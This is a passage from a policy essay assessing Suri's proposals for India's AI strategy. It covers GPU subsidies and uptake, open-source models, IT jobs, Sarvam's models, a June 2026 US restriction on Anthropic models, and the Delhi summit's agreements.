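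The number of AI centres has also grown, and the government had approved 58 by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Suri had asked for four to six well-funded centres, because he feared that poorly funded ones would fail to attract the best people. With 58 centres, each could easily end up with too few researchers and too little money.

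### An investor's remedies

Suri expects companies to do much of the work. Besides private data marketplaces, he wants India's IT services giants and conglomerates to fund AI research, and committees led by the private sector to monitor the public research centres. He wants professors to be free to found start-ups and own part of them, and engineers to leave multinationals' Indian research centres to start companies. Those centres and the multinationals' other Indian offices employed over 1.9 million people in the 2024 financial year, so even a small share of them would be many founders.

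As a venture investor, Suri stands to gain from several of these ideas. More start-ups from universities and multinationals would give his fund more companies to choose from, and cheaper data would lower their costs. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, and the paper states his role at the fund. He also doesn't ask for more public money for start-ups. He lists capital as one of his seven layers but not as one of the missing pieces, and Anandan, another investor, said at the summit that India had enough of it.

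A more serious difficulty is that companies tend to underfund basic research because they can't keep all the benefits, and professors who own shares have a reason to prefer work that will sell soon. Such incentives could produce many more companies without producing the top-tier research that Suri thinks India lacks most.

### Spare chips and long queues

International rankings show where India is behind, but not which shortage holds it back most. On Carnegie India's podcast, Suri called for equal emphasis on talent, data and research alongside compute, which avoids choosing between them. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, proposes choosing on the principle that governments should pay for what would not happen without them. He argues that chips get cheaper whether or not India subsidises them, so the money should go to data.

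Another way to find the constraint is to relieve one shortage and see what happens. The government has come close to doing this with chips. It first aimed for 10,000 GPUs and counted 38,000 by December 2025, according to PIB. Users pay a subsidised rate of about Rs. 65 an hour. However, the official totals can include GPUs that haven't been installed yet. By mid-2025, companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

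Demand has not kept up with the supply of GPUs. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million hours of GPU time for 237 projects, enough to keep 38,000 GPUs busy for only about ten days. The total doesn't include commercial customers and may leave out the chips given to developers of foundation models, so it isn't a full measure of use. But a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the government was likely to encourage suppliers to sell their capacity abroad.

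Later that month, the American research firm Rhodium Group reached a similar conclusion about India as a whole in *Hyperscaler Heaven*. It found domestic computing capacity "severely underutilized" despite the subsidies, and expected the country's new data centres to serve mainly foreign customers.

Indian companies nevertheless complain that they can't get chips. Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that the company was told to wait three to six months. The founder of the robotics company CynLr reported waits of three or four months and prices that could double or triple. *GPU Shortage, Not Funds, Chokes India's AI Dreams* reports that Raghav Chadha told Parliament that a shortage of GPUs, not of talent or funds, was holding India back.

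Both accounts can be true. Juspay and CynLr want to control their own hardware, while the Mission rents out time on shared machines, some of which use AMD or Intel chips instead of Nvidia's. A company may wait months for one kind of chip while another kind sits idle. The queues do weaken Sahdev's argument, since lower prices in a few years won't help a team that needs chips now.

The Rhodium finding supports half of Suri's thesis. As he predicted, cheap chips have not been enough to create a busy AI industry. But Rhodium Group blames weak domestic demand for AI, and Suri's seven layers include only what is needed to produce AI, not customers for it. If Indian businesses don't want to buy much AI, or prefer to use American models over the internet, training more researchers won't get the data centres fully used.

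His explanation may still be partly right, because weak demand for chips may reflect a shortage of teams able to train models. The Takshashila Institution found that over 85 per cent of the compute subsidy had gone to developing Indian generative models, at companies and projects such as Sarvam and BharatGen. This could be because India has few capable teams or because the government chose to favour these ones. Records of who applied for GPU time, who was refused and who left their hours unused would help to distinguish between these explanations.

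The government is adding 10,000 GPUs. Under the new terms, it will buy five years of GPU time in advance and pass it on to start-ups and researchers as they apply. This protects the suppliers if demand stays weak, but it commits still more of the Mission's money to compute before the users have appeared.

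## Arguments from current events: India's own models, open source and global rules

Suri objected to this preoccupation with chips as early as March 2025. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that competed with ChatGPT but had cost far less to train. *Learning from DeepSeek, honing India's AI strategy* (Suri, 2025), a column for the Hindustan Times, described India's reaction. The government promised an Indian large language model within months, invited proposals for foundation models and announced that start-ups and researchers could use more than 10,000 GPUs. Suri called the speed "laudable", but wrote that these were not the only priorities "or even the most important".

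The column records its author's opinion on a particular date without testing it, but the opinion was specific enough to check against later events.

### DeepSeek and open source

DeepSeek's low costs encouraged Suri because India prides itself on frugal innovation. If a good model can be built for less than American companies spend, a country with less money has a better chance of building one. But in his Carnegie paper, published a week earlier, Suri credited R1 partly to China's emphasis on research and talent. He also admitted that Indian companies could not yet compete on equal terms in foundation models. If he is right about China, India needs to spend years developing its own research and talent, and a model produced in a few months would not match DeepSeek's achievement.

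His other lesson, according to the summary printed above the column, was that India should support open-source AI, which would help its start-ups compete, while closed AI would deepen its dependence on foreign systems. Newspapers often write such summaries themselves, but this one is consistent with the paper, in which Suri also asks India to promote open-source AI.

The argument depends on where a model runs. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, so customers have to send it their queries, and the owner can raise the price, change the model or cut them off. A start-up that downloads an open model can run it on machines of its choice and retrain it on its own data, and nobody can take the copy back. The start-up still needs chips, and the developer may keep the next version closed.

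Many "open-source" models are also only partly open. Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, notes that the developers of open-weight models keep the training data, code and methods private. This may not matter to a company that builds applications, but it should matter to a country that wants to lead in research, because its scientists can adapt such a model and still not learn how to make one.

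Indian practice was already close to Suri's advice. Mittal cites a survey by India's competition regulator in which 76 per cent of start-ups said they built on open-source technology. With DeepSeek, policymakers were more worried about where the data went than about who had trained the model. The government restricted DeepSeek's own service because it stored data on Chinese servers, but in private discussions policymakers treated the model as a technical blueprint.

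Open-source models do more for India's independence than for its competitiveness. An Indian start-up can download DeepSeek's model, but so can its rivals in Jakarta and Boston. To beat them, it needs something they lack, such as better data or closer knowledge of its customers, so the shortages Suri describes in his paper still matter.

### Jobs in IT services

Suri returned to these subjects a year later in *India's AI Moment?*, an episode of the Carnegie Endowment's India podcast, Grand Tamasha, released on 11 March 2026. He and the host, Milan Vaishnav, discussed India's elusive "DeepSeek moment", its own language models, its scientific talent and the effect of AI on its services industry. The published notes list these topics but not his answers. They also list his November 2024 column, "Winning the AI race with research talent", so he was interested in research talent before the excitement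 over DeepSeek.

Suri writes most fully about jobs in the 2025 paper. India's IT services companies employ large numbers of engineers to write and maintain software for foreign clients. Employers complain that many engineering graduates aren't ready for work, and Suri fears that these graduates won't be able to compete with AI at basic coding. He also warns of structural unemployment, meaning lasting job losses because the economy no longer needs certain skills. He argues that Western countries are short of workers while India has plenty, so India should use AI to make its workers more productive rather than replace them. He wants the IT companies to set aggressive retraining targets, and he expects a worldwide shortage of AI professionals that Indians could fill.

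But higher productivity can itself eliminate jobs. If one engineer with an AI tool can do the work of three, the company needs fewer engineers unless clients order much more software. Those clients are mostly abroad, and the Indian government can't tell them how to spend what they save. Retraining helps only if a similar number of new jobs appear, and Suri doesn't estimate how many jobs would be lost or created. In his podcast conversation with the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, Suri discussed the risk that AI would displace 10 to 20 per cent of office jobs, but the paper has no comparable figure for India.

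ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, warned that cheap open models like DeepSeek's could start to displace low-cost services and erode India's advantage in IT. The models that Suri wants Indian start-ups to use could therefore take work from the country's most successful technology industry. At least one large IT company, HCLTech, has invested in an Indian alternative. It put $150 million into Sarvam's June 2026 funding round, Business Today reported, the kind of spending Suri had hoped to see from the industry.

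### Sarvam's models and the foreign layers beneath them

Sarvam gave the government its Indian models at the Delhi summit in February 2026, about a year after they were promised. It released two, trained with government-subsidised computing, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The release met two of the aims in Suri's column, since the models were both Indian and open. It also showed that an Indian team could train foundation models despite the shortages he had described, though not that the team could match the leading developers.

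Kiran Gajendra, a network and security architect, argues in ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) that the models still depend on foreign suppliers. Sarvam trained them on roughly 4,000 Nvidia chips. Three companies, none of them Indian, make the memory in those chips. Two American companies supply the software for designing the chips, a Dutch company supplies the machines that etch them, and a Taiwanese company packages them. Gajendra concludes that a country's independence is limited by the supplier it would find hardest to replace.

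He compares AI with oil. India buys crude from about 40 countries, so it could turn to Russia when Russian oil was cheap and pull back after American sanctions. It can spread its purchases of models and cloud services in the same way, but only one company makes the most advanced etching machines. Gajendra's rule is to diversify where there are many suppliers and build where there is a monopoly. He then advises India to concentrate on packaging, assembly and chips for its own languages, and to stay out of the race for the most advanced factories. This advice is sensible but leaves the tightest monopolies in place.

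Gajendra also explains that private investors avoid Indian frontier models because such models would compete with the free versions of American chatbots and with Chinese models that anyone can download. China's developers, by contrast, grew in a protected home market. This complicates Suri's account of DeepSeek, because protection may have mattered as much as research talent. Open source therefore affects Indian companies differently, cutting costs for those that build applications and undercutting those that train models.

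### The June 2026 restriction

In mid-June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the US company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic withdrew both models, then restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July after what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called a fragile truce with the administration.

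Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from India's ruling party, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", according to IANS's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). Stan (2026) described proposals for a $5 billion annual fund, about 19 times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget, and calls to embrace open-source models in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government had begun to plan AI infrastructure under domestic control.

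Supporters of a sovereign model can make a strong case from these events. Washington acted without notice, and India had done nothing to provoke it. Although India had joined the American-led Pax Silica group four months earlier, the order covered Indians along with every other foreign national. If hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on a foreign model, a cut-off could stop them all on the same day. India couldn't train a replacement in a week, so it needs a model and a team in place beforehand.

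They can also reply to Gajendra that a hosted model stops when its owner switches it off, whereas chips already in an Indian data centre keep working if the United States bans further sales. Dependence on foreign chips would therefore slow India's next model but not shut down its current one.

The alternative is selective dependence, or buying most layers abroad while ensuring that no single supplier can halt anything essential. The restriction lasted less than three weeks and affected two models from one company. These were Anthropic's most capable models, and Sarvam's could not replace them. Users with simpler needs could have switched to another supplier or to an open model on Indian machines. Both options cost much less than $5 billion a year.

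India also used diplomacy. In talks in Washington, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, sought protection against "abrupt" cut-offs in access, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, reported that the Indian government said the Americans had promised continued access. The promise has some value, but the US made it while the two models were still unavailable, and a later administration could reverse it.

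A deal with the United Arab Emirates illustrates selective dependence. During the Delhi summit, the Emirati group G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India capable of eight billion billion calculations a second. The funding is Emirati and the American company Cerebras is a partner, but Indian rules will apply and the data must stay in India. Joshi treats this as an example of "managed interdependence". The deal gives India another source of capital and an alternative to Nvidia, though not to American technology.

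Urvashi Aneja (2026) goes further in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, arguing that India's opportunity is to make AI useful to real people. In Aneja's view, India should manage its dependence on others and measure what AI does for those people, without trying to win the race for the most advanced model.

The June restriction is a strong argument for keeping a working model inside India but a weaker one for training it there, because a downloaded foreign model would also have kept working after the order. The difference would matter if foreign developers stopped releasing open models, or released only ones far behind the best. India would then need people who could continue developing models themselves. How much India should spend to prepare for such a change depends on how likely it is, and the events of June provide little evidence about that.

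Suri wrote his column and paper more than a year before the restriction, so readers can only infer how his arguments apply to it. He agrees with advocates of a sovereign model about the danger of closed foreign systems. His arguments also imply that a crash programme would disappoint if India spent the money on chips and a single model before it had enough researchers and data. His preference for open source suggests that he would accept selective dependence on foreign models that India can run and modify. He would probably object if India only adapted other people's models, because he wants it to lead in research as well as applications.

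Neither side has a settled measure of success. IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026) reported that experts in New Delhi were still discussing how to define and measure AI sovereignty in December 2026. They wanted a classification that could guide government purchases and investment. Without one, a minister can call a model sovereign because Indians trained it, even if critics object that it depends on foreign chips.

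### Suri's proposals for global rules

The United States imposed and lifted the June restriction on its own authority. Suri wants countries such as India to have more influence over who gets AI and on what terms. In the conclusion of his paper, he warns of a "Second Great Divergence" between countries that have AI and countries that don't. Historians use "Great Divergence" for the period when western Europe pulled far ahead of the rest of the world in wealth and power, so the phrase links his argument about diplomacy to the history in his book. He wants India to be a strong voice for the Global South and to work with countries in a similar position to prevent another such divide.

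He also wants to apply the methods of India's digital public infrastructure to AI. One example he gives is Open Cloud Compute, an Indian initiative to connect many computing providers through common standards. Another is a global data commons, a pool of data that developers in different countries could use. He admits that the idea needs more research.

UPI works well because payment messages are tiny and the system can carry billions of them, but a GPU that is training one company's model can't train another's at the same time. Common standards can therefore help customers find spare chips but can't create more of them. Data can be copied without limit, but Suri argues elsewhere in the paper that India needs data its competitors lack. A global commons that included the best Indian data would give that advantage away. He doesn't say which data India should share and which it should keep.

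Suri also suggests that India form a coalition with Europe, the Middle East and others around open-source standards for AI, and he wants it to take a larger part in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Companies often have to meet these bodies' standards to sell abroad. A country that helps write the standards can make sure they suit products designed for its own conditions, such as a voice service for people who switch between Hindi and English. The work is slow and requires specialists, but India could do it without having a leading model.

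The 2022 Carnegie panel on Suri's book advised against exporting India's digital systems as a model and preferred specific applications that would find their own markets abroad. The Carnegie Endowment summary doesn't name the speakers who gave this advice, but Suri was on the panel, so he may have agreed with some of it.

The panel's approach has a practical advantage. A clinic in Kenya can buy an Indian diagnostic tool without waiting for its government to redesign the national identity system, and the seller learns whether the tool works from the clinic's decision to pay for it or not. But selling applications wouldn't give India the say in international rules that Suri wants. The Indian government has since chosen the route the panel advised against. At the Delhi summit it offered its digital infrastructure and low-cost AI models to more than 45 countries, according to the Indian think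 tank Gateway House, which described India as positioning itself as a "provider of choice". The offer doesn't show that those countries want the technology, and any that accepted it would depend on India in some of the ways that India hopes to avoid depending on the United States.

### What the Delhi summit agreed

The summit adopted several ideas close to Suri's. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the Delhi Declaration. Mittal notes that the declaration recognises open-source AI as a way to spread and adapt the technology, but makes openness depend on the context. Suri's column argued for open source with fewer qualifications.

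The declaration also included a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI resources. The charter came with MAITRI, a platform meant to connect governments and researchers to the building blocks of AI so that each country doesn't have to start from scratch. Carnegie India reports that Saurabh Garg traced both to the principles behind Aadhaar, UPI and the IndiaAI Mission. Both closely resemble what Suri had proposed a year earlier, but that doesn't mean he influenced them, since Indian officials had been promoting their digital infrastructure abroad for years.

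Twenty-two countries endorsed a more detailed guidance note on AI governance, a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration. The note lists the issues that a national policy should address and lets each country decide how to address them. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the working group that wrote it. He said in the podcast episode *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) that almost none of the note's supporters would have signed it if it had been prescriptive.

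His group also planned a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests and good practice for countries with few resources. The Commons didn't get enough money to develop its own tests, so it will begin by collecting other people's. AI companies separately promised to consider the Global South and to publish figures on how people use their models, although two refused to sign.

These agreements gave India a prominent place in the discussion but little control over the technology. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took American support for the declaration as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. The Americans at the summit promoted their own chips, cloud services and models as the way for partners to become "sovereign". Four months later, nothing in the declaration prevented the order to Anthropic.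 Suri's coalitions would face the same problem unless their members had something to withhold in return.

### Safety and openness

Suri says little about safety. In the paper he asks India to work with the United States, Europe, Australia, Japan and other friendly countries to counter unethical uses of AI and agree on guardrails for its development. He does not appear to have set out a developed view on catastrophic risk or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

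The same passage of the paper calls for more open-source development, but Suri doesn't explain how to reconcile that with guardrails. Mittal points out that developers can download an open model and remove its safety mechanisms. Outside researchers can also inspect it for faults, which is much harder with a closed model. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a foreign government can't take it away from an Indian hospital, but no government can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

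India's official position puts the benefits first. Ravindran argued that existential risk was the wrong opening subject for a summit in the Global South, where AI could improve basic health care and education for huge numbers of people. He rejected the criticism that the Delhi summit had neglected safety, saying that more than 60 per cent of its events dealt with safety, access, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That figure does not settle the argument, because the category is broad enough to include a session on cheaper computing. He also acknowledged that the most serious risks had changed over the past year in ways that would once have seemed speculative.

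Ravindran thinks governments may have to deal with one another directly because the best models are concentrated in two countries. Until now, they have mostly talked to companies. Within a week of that conversation's release, Krishnan was in Washington talking to the American government. He wanted reliable access to the models, but the Americans had restricted them because of what people might do with them. If India wants influence over such decisions, it will need a position on which models are too dangerous to release, and Suri's proposals for open source don't yet include one.
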